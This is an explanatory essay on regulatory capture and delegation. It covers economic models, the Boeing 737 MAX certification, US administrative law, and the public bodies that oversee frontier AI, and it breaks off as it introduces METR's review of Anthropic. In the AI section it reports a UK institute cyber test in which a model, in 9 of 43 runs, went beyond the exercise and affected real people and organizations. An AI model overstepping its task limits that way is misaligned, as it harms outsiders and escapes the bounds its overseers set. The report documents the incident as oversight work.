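Companies can exploit an agency's reliance on them for information. A company that expects a strict rule can exaggerate the cost. Without lying, it can also leave a worrying question unstudied so that it has nothing to disclose, or pay for just enough research to get the decision it wants. Economists call it regulatory capture when an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates at the public's expense. The usual explanation is bribes, or officials who hope for well-paid jobs in the industry.

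Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, shows how an industry could get lenient treatment from honest officials. Suppose an electricity company's costs are equally likely to have risen or fallen, and only the company knows which. A state commission must decide whether to be tough or generous about prices. The company threatens to publicize any tough decision that turns out to be wrong, and says nothing about generous mistakes.

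A commissioner who can judge the direction of costs correctly only 60 per cent of the time will be wrong in 40 per cent of cases if they follow that judgement. Half of those errors will be too tough on the company, which will expose them. If the commissioner is always generous instead, they will be wrong half the time but never in public. A commissioner who wants peers and future employers to think well of them may therefore prefer to be generous every time. Leaver finds that less able commissioners will be too generous some of the time, while able ones try to get the decision right.

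Leaver then compared this theory with capture by bribery, using data on US state utility commissions. If companies buy influence, and longer terms make it cheaper to buy, then longer terms should lead to fewer price reviews when costs are falling. If commissioners are instead protecting their reputations, longer terms should lead to more reviews, because commissioners have less need to impress their next employer. The data supported the second prediction. Extending a term from five years to six raised the annual chance of a review by about 6 percentage points on average, and by 12 points for companies with the lowest operating costs.

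A term one year longer was also associated with a fall in household electricity prices of 0.067 cents per kilowatt-hour. Leaver values this at about $20 a year per household, but this assumes household use of about 31,000 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly three times the usual American figure. At typical use, the saving would be about $7. The result counts against one version of capture, in which long terms make officials cheaper to buy. It doesn't rule out capture through friendship or through an agency's dependence on the company's data.

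### Tai's case for keeping politicians away from the evidence

Tai argues that a company may produce better evidence for an agency than for politicians because it does only as much research as the decision-maker demands.

Suppose a new drug is equally likely to work or to do harm. Congress gains 4 if a drug that works reaches patients, 6 if a harmful one is stopped, and nothing from a mistake. Without evidence, it would reject the drug and gain 3 on average. If it follows the result of a trial that is right with probability g, it gains 5g on average, so it will follow any trial that is right at least 60 per cent of the time.

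A company that knows this will run a trial of exactly that quality. Congress then gets 5 × 0.6, or 3, the same as if it had rejected every drug without reading the evidence. Congress can't get a better trial by threatening to ignore this one, because once it has the evidence, it has no reason to carry out the threat.

Now suppose Congress leaves the decision to an agency that gains 2 from approving a drug that works and 8 from stopping a harmful one. The agency will act only on a trial that is right at least 80 per cent of the time. If a trial that accurate is still worth its cost to the company, the company runs it, and the payoff to Congress rises to 4. In this example the agency has no more scientific skill than Congress, and it is useful only because it demands a more accurate trial than Congress would.

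An agency can be too hard to satisfy. If it demanded a trial that was right 90 per cent of the time, and running one would lose the company money, the company would do no research. The agency would then reject every drug, and Congress would be back at 3. Tai finds that the best agency demands the most accurate trial the company would still be willing to run.

Congress can still make the final decision, provided that the company may talk only to the agency and the agency decides what to pass on. But a law forcing the agency to hand over all the research would undo the benefit, because the company could again aim at the 60 per cent that satisfies Congress. Tai therefore prefers to remedy capture with ethics rules that keep officials sceptical, rather than with unconditional transparency. However, outsiders also need the evidence to tell whether officials are still sceptical.

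Tai's main illustration is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose power to keep drugs off the market gives companies a reason to run careful trials. Members of Congress have sometimes pressed the agency to approve particular drugs. These facts make the theory plausible for drugs but don't test it, because the FDA's scientists also know a great deal that legislators don't. The model also assumes that whoever receives a company's research can tell how good it is, and that the company can't fake the results. Those assumptions fail badly in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX.

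### The Boeing 737 MAX

Congress makes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responsible for approving aircraft designs, and has long let it delegate part of the work to private individuals. Since 2009 the FAA has authorized a unit of Boeing's own employees to check designs on its behalf. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, the unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office overseeing Boeing had about 45 staff. On 3 October 2018 Congress passed a law encouraging the FAA to delegate even more.

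The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. At first MCAS was meant for rare high-speed manoeuvres and could move the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The new version could activate on a reading from a single sensor, and activate again if that reading stayed wrong.

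On 29 October 2018 a faulty reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crew lost control. The same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Investigations by a House committee, the Transportation Department's inspector general and a panel of international regulators later established much of what each group had known before the first crash:

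| Group | What it knew about MCAS |
|---|---|
| Congress | Nothing specific; it had approved the system of delegation, not the aircraft |
| FAA engineers responsible for certification | The original version; key engineers were unaware of the 2016 change |
| FAA staff who set pilot training | The original version; they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual |
| FAA flight-test staff | That Boeing had extended it to low speeds |
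| Some Boeing employees acting for the FAA | That a Boeing test pilot had reacted too slowly to a simulated MCAS failure in 2012 |
| Boeing's engineers | The full design, but not how crews would cope with a real sensor failure |
| Airline pilots | In most cases, not that MCAS existed |

In the 2012 test, the pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the outcome catastrophic. The House investigators found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA. They also found minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees worried that describing MCAS as a new function would lead to more certification work and pilot training. An employee who was supposed to represent the FAA's interests agreed that Boeing should describe it to outsiders as part of an older system.

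Boeing had a financial motive to avoid a simulator training requirement, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million for each aircraft if pilots needed that training to move to the MAX. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA's training staff about MCAS. One of those pilots was the only person prosecutors charged, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

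The FAA had also weakened its own position by handing more of the work to Boeing as the project went on. By late 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency knew of the danger, but it warned pilots and wrongly judged that this would be enough while Boeing worked on the software. It let the aircraft fly and grounded it only after the second crash.

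### What the 2020 law changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, several provisions of which match problems described in the delegation models. One of these problems is hidden information. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical controls without a command from the pilots, including how it might fail, and they can face penalties for withholding this information. The requirement works only if the FAA can discover what a company has left out.

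Other provisions are meant to make the people doing the checking more independent of their employer. The FAA must approve the employees whom a company selects for the work and give them FAA advisers, and managers may not interfere with their decisions, but the company still pays them. Interference had been a problem before the law. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the employees who answered reported some undue pressure.

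The law also requires the FAA to check assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates approval of a critical design feature. This requirement would have covered MCAS, because Boeing had assumed that crews would recognize a failure and react within seconds. The law provided for more FAA specialists as well, without whom the other provisions would have little effect.

Delegation continued under the law. In February 2024, a group of experts set up by the law reported that Boeing's reorganization had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against employees in the unit but had not removed them. In January 2024, a panel had blown off a 737 MAX 9 in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without four bolts, and the FAA responded by limiting Boeing's production. The failure was in manufacturing, not design approval, but US accident investigators blamed weak FAA oversight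 as well as Boeing.

The FAA has since returned some of the work to Boeing. In June 2025 it renewed Boeing's authorization for three years, so Boeing employees are still acting for the FAA in 2026. In September 2025 it also began letting Boeing issue final safety certificates for some new aircraft again, in alternate weeks with the FAA's own inspectors. Alternating lets the FAA compare Boeing's inspections directly with its own, which it could not do if it delegated them all. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the criminal case against Boeing for misleading the FAA, at the Justice Department's request. The threat of prosecution had led Boeing to make large payments, but the case ended without a conviction.

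### Aims, information or research?

Hidden information best explains the MAX case, at least up to the first crash. The FAA's training staff would probably have decided differently had they known about the low-speed version of MCAS. Boeing employees kept quiet because the company's aims differed from the agency's. Both premises of the basic model were necessary, because Boeing would have volunteered the facts if it had wanted more training, and the FAA would not have needed to be told if it had already known them.

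Too little research also played a part. Boeing had tested what would happen if MCAS moved the tail by mistake, but had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause it, with all the alarms that would go off at the same time. Boeing had little incentive to run that test, because a bad result would have been expensive and nobody at the FAA was asking for the test. Tai's model predicts that a company will do only the research its judge demands. The FAA had left much of the judging to Boeing's own employees, which is close to the opposite of the sceptical agency that Tai recommends.

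Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority fits the FAA and Boeing well. The FAA kept formal authority over the aircraft, but with 45 people overseeing 1,500 it had lost much of its real authority. Their argument that delegation encourages learning is less reassuring than usual here, because Boeing's engineers had much more reason to learn how to make MCAS work than to find out how it could kill people.

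None of these models explains why the FAA's flight-test staff knew that MCAS had changed while the engineers and training staff who needed the information did not. The models assume that an agency either knows something or doesn't. In a large agency, one office can lack information it needs for a decision even though another office has it and nobody is hiding anything. Neither a stricter agency nor a more honest company would have fixed that problem.

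## Courts, presidents and the cost of making rules

An American agency that makes a major rule usually has to satisfy the White House and the courts, which the FAA did not have to do before it approved the 737 MAX. Staff at the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) read the draft before publication, and judges may read the final version if someone sues. Both know less about the subject than the agency does and can't write a better rule themselves, but they can delay a rule, send it back or block it. This limits what the agency can do and adds time and work to rulemaking.

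### Hard look review

*State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court's leading decision on how judges should review technical choices, concerned a safety requirement that an agency had dropped. In 1977 the Transportation Department ordered carmakers to install airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. By 1981 nearly all carmakers planned to use automatic belts that drivers could detach and leave detached. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, under a new president, decided that the requirement might save few lives and cancelled it.

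All nine justices found the cancellation arbitrary because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. Five also thought the agency had given up on the belts too quickly. In the passage that Stephenson quotes, the Court required agencies to examine the relevant data and show "a rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". Lawyers call this hard look review. The justices didn't need to know how an airbag works to see that the agency had left airbags out of its reasoning.

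Judges have disagreed about how closely courts should examine agency decisions under the "hard look" doctrine, which began in the federal appeals court in Washington in the early 1970s. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, describe the views of two judges on that court. David Bazelon wanted courts to check that an agency had reasoned its way to a decision. Harold Leventhal wanted them to review the technical substance as well, which would have required judges to learn the science.

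In Stephenson's terms, hard look review puts an enactment cost on any change to the status quo, including the removal of a rule. It can therefore protect existing rules from a new president as well as protect industry from new rules. Four justices in *State Farm* were uneasy about protecting rules in this way, because they thought a change of president was a perfectly reasonable basis for an agency to reconsider a rule's costs and benefits.

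### Review by the president's budget office

White House review of agency rules began modestly under President Nixon. President Carter required agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of major rules. President Reagan's Executive Order 12,291 (1981) required agencies to send proposals to the budget office before publishing them and, as far as the law allowed, to regulate only if benefits outweighed costs. President Clinton replaced it in 1993 with Executive Order 12,866, which kept the review but required only that benefits "justify" costs.

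OIRA has no formal veto, but it can return a draft for further consideration, and Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson note that in practice it can delay a rule indefinitely. One worker safety rule spent three years at OIRA, according to the Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification*. Yackee and Yackee also cite an estimate that a single study of a rule's effects may cost more than $2 million and take a year or more of staff time.

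Defenders think OIRA corrects for officials who focus too narrowly on one problem. Critics say worthwhile rules get stuck there and never take effect, sometimes for political reasons.

### Whether review makes agencies learn more

Supporters of hard look review expect it to prompt agencies to do research, while opponents expect it to divert staff to compiling records for lawyers. In Stephenson's model, the effect of enactment costs can outweigh either of these effects.

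In the earlier worked example, an agency that expected a rule to be worth 0.4 learned its true value 18 per cent of the time when enactment was free and 32 per cent when it cost 0.2. Suppose the opponents are right that preparing for court also makes research more expensive, and that the increase is 50 per cent. The agency still learns the true value 21 per cent of the time, more than it would without review. Research has to become about twice as expensive before review leaves the agency less informed.

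An agency that expects the rule to be worth −0.4 would not regulate without further evidence, and an enactment cost of 0.2 cuts its chance of learning the truth from 18 per cent to 8. If the supporters are right and good research halves the cost of getting the rule through review, the chance recovers only to 12.5 per cent. Judges who want better evidence would therefore do better to scrutinise most closely the rules that the agency favoured from the start, and to go easier on those it was first inclined against, though they rarely know which kind they are reviewing.

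Stephenson also reports some evidence that judges scrutinize a rule more closely when they dislike the result. If so, agencies will find it hardest to make the rules that judges oppose, whether or not the extra scrutiny leads to better research.

### Work that reviewers can see

Judges and OIRA see only part of what an agency does. In Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's model, when an overseer can only block rules and can't see all of an agency's work, the agency does too much of the work the overseer can see and too little of the rest.

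A court can tell whether an agency followed the required steps, compiled a detailed record and answered the objections it received. It is less able to tell whether the science is sound, and it may not know about the informal conversations in which much of the analysis happens. OIRA's staff are good at judging cost-benefit studies of things that are easy to count, but they may be worse at judging environmental damage, fairness, or how the public feels about a risk. An agency that wants to satisfy both the courts and OIRA will produce a long legal record and many numbers. A reviewer who looked only at the benefits the EPA could value in the 2024 asbestos rule would have thought the ban almost worthless.

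Presidents have tried to widen what OIRA can assess. Clinton ordered it to consider costs and benefits that are hard to quantify, and OIRA later hired more scientists. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson doubt that hiring experts can fully solve the problem, because experts cost money and the overseer then has to supervise them.

The model's result also depends on how written analysis and informal consultation affect each other. If thorough written analysis makes consultation much more productive, an agency that has to do more analysis will also choose to consult more, and the distortion disappears. This seems plausible for some rules, such as those where a published estimate prompts companies to provide better figures.

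Overseers sometimes overrule agencies, and many lawyers think the fear of being overruled has made agencies slow to make rules. This never happens in the model, because the agency foresees what the overseer will accept.

### Do these burdens slow rule-making?

Critics say that review by courts and presidents has "ossified" rule-making, leaving it so slow and costly that agencies abandon useful rules or never start them. Yackee and Yackee tested this claim on the Interior Department, whose main rule-writing agencies existed before that review tightened in the 1970s. They collected the department's notice-and-comment rules from 1950 to 1990, a total of 2,792 proposals and 2,718 final rules.

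If review deterred rules, the numbers should have fallen after 1975. Instead, the department proposed and issued over 50 per cent more rules a year from 1976 to 1990 than it had from 1955 to 1975. (The comparison starts in 1955 because the department had made little effort to follow the procedure before then.)

Agencies differed widely within the total. The Fish and Wildlife Service increased its output by more than 170 per cent after the Endangered Species Act of 1973 made it responsible for protecting species, while its other rules held steady at about sixteen a year. The Bureau of Indian Affairs issued 36 per cent fewer final rules, at a time when Congress had largely lost interest in it. The number of rules seems to depend on what Congress asks for, so it is a weak measure of the burden of review. Agencies with more to do may issue more rules even if each one has become harder to make.

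Speed is a better measure. The Yackees found only a small difference between the two periods in the average time from proposal to final rule, and most rules took less than a year. Their earlier study of all federal agencies from 1983 to 2006, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), found that procedural burdens might even speed rules up, although this effect may fade or reverse as a proposal gets older. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules that found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took.

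*Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (Pierce 2012) makes a strong reply to the Yackees, who measured the time a rule took from the publication of its proposal. Courts expect a proposal to be nearly complete, so agencies do most of the work before publishing it. Pierce cites a study of ninety EPA rules in which the agency spent about four years on a rule before proposing it and a year and a half afterwards. At that ratio, a rule that took two years after its proposal would have taken a total of more than seven. For example, the 2024 asbestos ban took just under two years from proposal to final rule, but the EPA had finished its risk evaluation sixteen months before the proposal.

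Pierce also argues that nobody should expect review to slow routine rules. In Pierce's view, it slows the hundred or so rules each year that have large economic effects and powerful opponents, and an average that includes thousands of minor rules will hide that delay. Pierce questions the choice of dates as well, because appeals courts were already imposing heavy burdens before 1975, and the Supreme Court removed some of them in 1973 and 1978.

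These are good objections, but they don't establish the opposite conclusion. Pierce concedes that the studies of major rules mostly cover one or a few cases each, and that nobody had examined a large sample systematically. Some rules may also be slow because they are difficult.

William Jordan, a law professor, followed the rules that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., sent back to agencies between 1985 and 1995. In fifty-six of sixty-one cases, the agency recovered at least part of what it had wanted, often by explaining the same rule better. The count leaves out rules that agencies never attempted. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, turned away from rule-making after losing six of twelve court cases over its rules. It relied instead on recalls of defective cars, over which it had lost only one case.

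On this evidence, review does little to slow ordinary rules. It probably slows some of the most important rules, and it can lead an agency to stop making rules altogether, though nobody has measured how often that happens.

### The case for keeping some distance from the president

Stephenson (2008), in *Optimal Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, argues that a majority of voters will usually be better off if the president's control over agencies is incomplete. Many American lawyers think the president should have as much control as possible, because the president answers to a national electorate and officials do not. Stephenson disagrees while accepting that presidents respond to voters, that agencies don't, and even that agencies have no special expertise.

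Presidents match the median voter only on average. One is too far left and the next too far right, and these errors don't cancel out for a voter who lives under both. Stephenson compares this to an archer who misses by ten inches, half the time to the left and half the time to the right. The average position of the arrows is the bull's-eye, but an archer who always misses by two inches to the right is closer with every shot.

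In one of Stephenson's examples, the median voter wants the Justice Department to spend 3 per cent of its enforcement budget on immigration cases. The career staff want 2 per cent. A Democratic president wants 1 per cent and a Republican wants 5 per cent, and each party wins the presidency half the time.

| Who has control | Result under a Democrat | Result under a Republican | Average distance from the voter |
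|---|---|---|---|
| The president | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| The staff | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Shared: the president moves the staff's policy a third of the way | 1.67 | 3 | 0.67 |

Shared control works because a president needs time and political capital to influence an agency, and each further step takes more than the last. If rules make control harder, policy moves most toward the agency's position under the president whose views are furthest from it. Here it moves by 2 points under the Republican and only 0.67 under the Democrat, so the two results end up closer together.

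Too much insulation is also harmful. If the staff wanted to spend 8 per cent, the voter would do best with a president who could move policy about five-sevenths of the way. Stephenson finds that the right amount of insulation falls as the agency becomes more biased, as presidents become more responsive, and as voters' views become less stable. It reaches zero only in special cases, such as a president who always wants what the median voter wants.

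The argument concerns only whether policy follows the majority, so it doesn't address the view that the Constitution gives the president control regardless of the consequences. It is also hard to apply, because an agency's bias can't be measured directly and supporters of presidential control tend to think that agencies are very biased.

### From Chevron to Loper Bright

Over four decades, American courts have changed their view of who should interpret unclear statutes. *Chevron* (1984) concerned whether a "stationary source" of air pollution meant each piece of equipment or a whole plant. The EPA had switched to the whole-plant reading, which let a company install a dirtier machine if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. The Supreme Court told judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have chosen another.

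In the basic model, *Chevron* widened the range of policies open to the agent, much as raising a cap does. It also lowered the enactment cost, because agencies had less to fear from lawsuits. The Court reasoned that judges are not experts in the field and that agencies answer to an elected president. Critics objected that agencies could enlarge their own powers and that the law could change with every election.

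The major questions doctrine further limited agencies' discretion over the biggest decisions. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic and political significance. The case concerned an EPA plan that would have moved electricity generation away from coal. Supporters of the doctrine argue that elected legislators should make such choices because they depend on values. The dissenting justices replied that Congress writes broad statutes because it can't foresee every problem. If Spence is right that Congress can rarely agree on a major law, taking a decision from an agency will often mean that nobody makes it.

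*Loper Bright* (2024) overruled *Chevron* in a dispute over whether herring fishermen had to pay for government observers on their boats. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's view persuasive. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that courts, not agencies, have special competence in resolving statutory ambiguities. In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan gave examples of ambiguities that call for scientific knowledge, such as when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein".

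In the models, this changes who decides, and therefore how biased and how informed the decision is. As in the basic model, a neutral court does better than a biased expert agency only if the court's ignorance does less harm than the agency's bias. Roberts's argument is strong for disputes about grammar, while Kagan's is strong for those about chemistry. Assuming that the court is neutral also makes it look better than it is, since judges have leanings too.

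Much therefore depends on where judges draw the line between law and fact. *Loper Bright* left agencies' factual findings under the older, more lenient test and accepted that Congress may expressly give an agency discretion. Two decisions in 2025 fell on opposite sides of the line. In the first, in January, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit struck down the Federal Communications Commission's "net neutrality" rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. The case turned partly on how the technology works, but the judges treated the question as one of law and decided for themselves that broadband is an "information service" under the statute. Courts applying *Chevron* had let the commission classify it either way.

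In May the Supreme Court sided with the agency in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about the environmental study for a planned railway in Utah. It said that courts should decide for themselves what a statute means but defer substantially to the agency on the detail and scope of a technical study. A company that expects to lose on the science now has good reason to present its complaint as a question of law. The asbestos litigation ended too early to show how far courts will accept that tactic.

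### The end of most independent commissions

While courts were taking questions of law away from agencies, the president was gaining control of them. For decades OIRA did not review the rules of independent agencies such as the FTC, whose commissioners the president could dismiss only for cause. President Trump ended that exemption in February 2025 with Executive Order 14215, which did not cover the Federal Reserve's monetary policy decisions. The order also required these agencies to follow the president's and the attorney general's interpretations of the law.

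Review adds an enactment cost that the commissions had not faced, while the instruction on legal readings moves their preferred policies towards the president's. Supporters want one elected official to answer for the whole executive branch. Critics fear delays and political pressure on decisions that Congress meant to insulate from politics. Stephenson's argument implies that the added cost might lead a commission to study its favourite proposals more carefully and neglect the ones it doubted.

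The Supreme Court then removed most of the legal protection behind that independence. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, without claiming inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the grounds listed in the statute. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court ruled six to three for the president and overruled a 1935 precedent. HR Law Watch's *Supreme Court Affirms Presidential Power to Fire Executive Agency Officials at Will* (2026) quotes the ruling's central statement, that "the President may remove his subordinates at will".

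The ruling has limits. Roberts cited the Federal Reserve's board and specialist courts such as the Tax Court as bodies that do not necessarily hold executive power, according to McGraw Hill's *Trump v. Slaughter Supreme Court Ruling Explained* (2026). In a separate case, the Court found that the administration had not given a Federal Reserve official a chance to answer the charges against her, as the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* reports.

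The majority reasoned mainly that officials who use the president's power should be accountable to the president. Under Stephenson's 2008 model, the decision makes commissions easier for presidents to control, so policy should swing further when the presidency changes hands. Voters gain if the commissions' policies were far from what voters wanted, but lose if the commissions mostly restrained presidents of both parties. Control still takes effort, because a president has limited time and career staff still do most of the work. Presidents could already change a commission by choosing its members, as Nixon did with the FTC.

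Congress may be the larger loser. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) points out that Congress created many of these agencies expecting them to have some independence from the White House. If an agency's aims now follow the president's more closely, the ally principle implies that Congress will delegate less when the other party holds the White House. Congress can't easily take back the powers it has already delegated, because the president can veto a bill that does so.

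## Public bodies that oversee advanced AI

Britain and the United States each announced a public body to test advanced AI in November 2023, and the European Commission set up its AI Office a few months later. All three deal with frontier models, the most capable AI systems from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The British and American bodies test models and give advice, but a company can refuse them access. The AI Office can demand information from developers, and the Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market.

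| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Ministers' decision | Executive decision; a House committee backed a bill in June 2026 | Commission decision, with powers from the EU AI Act |
| Size | £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff (2025) | Up to $10 million (fiscal 2026) | Over 125 staff (2025), many on other work |
| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement or by order |
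| Can demand information | No | No | Yes |
| Can set binding rules | No | No | The Commission can, within the Act |
| Can stop a release | No | No | No advance approval, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

### Testing by agreement in Britain and the United States

The UK AI Security Institute, known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the government's science and technology department. Ministers created it without an act of Parliament, so it depends on companies cooperating voluntarily.

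That goodwill can allow extensive testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. The test ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general releases, and the institute deliberately left the internet connected, as was its usual practice. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. The test revealed something important about the model, but only by affecting outsiders. The institute published a report on the incident in August 2026 and no longer connects these tests to the internet by default.

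The American centre, part of the Commerce Department, began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and later the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give it access to major new models before and after release, though no statute required them to.

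Legislators have agreed that they need expert help with AI, but they have lacked the expertise to judge how large the centre should be. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee voted unanimously in June to write the centre into law, with $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal because nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire.

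Meanwhile, the White House has become more closely involved with the centre. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House. According to that report, the commerce secretary had, about six months earlier, invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described the centre as an independent division of the Commerce Department whose officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

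The move may give the centre's findings more weight with the president. But according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the centre is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Congress and the public therefore cannot easily see its findings.

Some of the centre's tools come from industry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) covers DualChem, a test that the company Scale published to help government agencies judge the risk of using AI models in chemistry. Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought a large stake in Scale in 2025. That does not make the test bad, but it is another case of regulated firms shaping what an agency knows.

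All three public bodies pay much less than the companies they examine. In 2025, the British institute advertised technical jobs at about £65,000 to £145,000, which is generous for the civil service. Most US federal salaries are capped at about $197,000, and basic pay for the AI Office's contract specialists starts at roughly €4,000 a month before allowances. AI companies advertised research jobs in 2025 at more than $300,000, plus shares.

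### What the EU AI Office can compel

The AI Office is part of the European Commission's technology department. Its legal powers come from the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The office can require developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to hand over documents. If the documents are not enough, it can demand access to the model, including its source code, and test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so.

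If the office finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine these developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

These powers have limits. A developer does not need the office's approval before it releases a model, so the office may learn of a danger only after people are using the model. Many of the office's staff work on research funding and help for European industry rather than on enforcement. A legal right to see a model's source code is also of little use without staff who know what to look for, and the gap in pay makes them harder to hire.

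### Who sets the threshold

To decide which models were capable enough to need special rules, legislators chose to count the arithmetic operations used to train each model, because a developer knows that number before anyone has tested what the model can do. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

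An advanced chip of the kind common in 2024 might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach the European threshold in about 29 days and the American one in about 290 days.

Computation is only a rough guide to danger. Researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations, so models below a fixed threshold become more capable every year. The AI Act therefore lets the Commission change the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using criteria such as the model's abilities and number of users. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is not dangerous, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

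The Commission can change the threshold by "delegated act", which either the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block within three months, or six if they extend the deadline. They can also take back the Commission's power to make such changes. The US Congress had a similar check, the legislative veto, until the Supreme Court ruled it unconstitutional in 1983.

The legislators left officials to decide how safe a model has to be, which is a much larger question. The Act requires developers above the threshold to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, but it does not set an acceptable level of risk.

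A code of practice, which independent experts drafted under the AI Office's supervision and finished in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. A developer can sign the code or show in another way that it complies with the Act. The code asks each company to define the levels of risk it will accept and to justify them. Legislators have therefore passed the decision about acceptable risk to the Commission, which passed it to a group of experts, who passed part of it back to the companies, though the AI Office can still reject a company's reasoning.

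The EU has delayed parts of the Act, but not these duties, which began in August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The delay applies to the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, which were due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these rules. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until December 2027 for most high-risk uses and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

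### California, New York and the federal government

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that train a model above the threshold and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The office also receives summaries of the companies' assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

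Officials can punish a company for breaking these rules, but the law gives them no power to reject a weak framework or stop a release. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, far less than the maximum European fine. From 2027, a state department will recommend changes to the threshold every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. SB 53 thus gives officials much less discretion than the EU AI Act does and leaves the content of safety policy mostly to the companies.

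In a reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the chief executive of one of those companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, said that the company had played a key role in SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office within the state's financial regulator, and the office can write rules. The bill the legislature first passed would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban.

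The federal government has opposed much of this state legislation without replacing it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the states' rules stand unless Congress or a court overrides them.

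In Congress, Obernolte and a Democratic colleague, Lori Trahan, have drafted a framework that would override many state AI laws, add safety provisions for frontier models and give the federal testing centre a basis in statute. By late October 2026 Anthropic had also shared a draft bill with Congress. Mowshowitz lists the complaints of Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, who objected that the bill would override significant parts of state law and seemed to make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a company from developing or releasing a model. Mowshowitz was not sure that passing the bill would be better than passing nothing.

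### METR's review of Anthropic

Much of the outside scrutiny of AI companies comes from private bodies that the companies choose to give access to. One of the best known is METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. In August 2026 Anthropic issued a report on whether its models could cause a catastrophe, with some passages removed from the public version. One part concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

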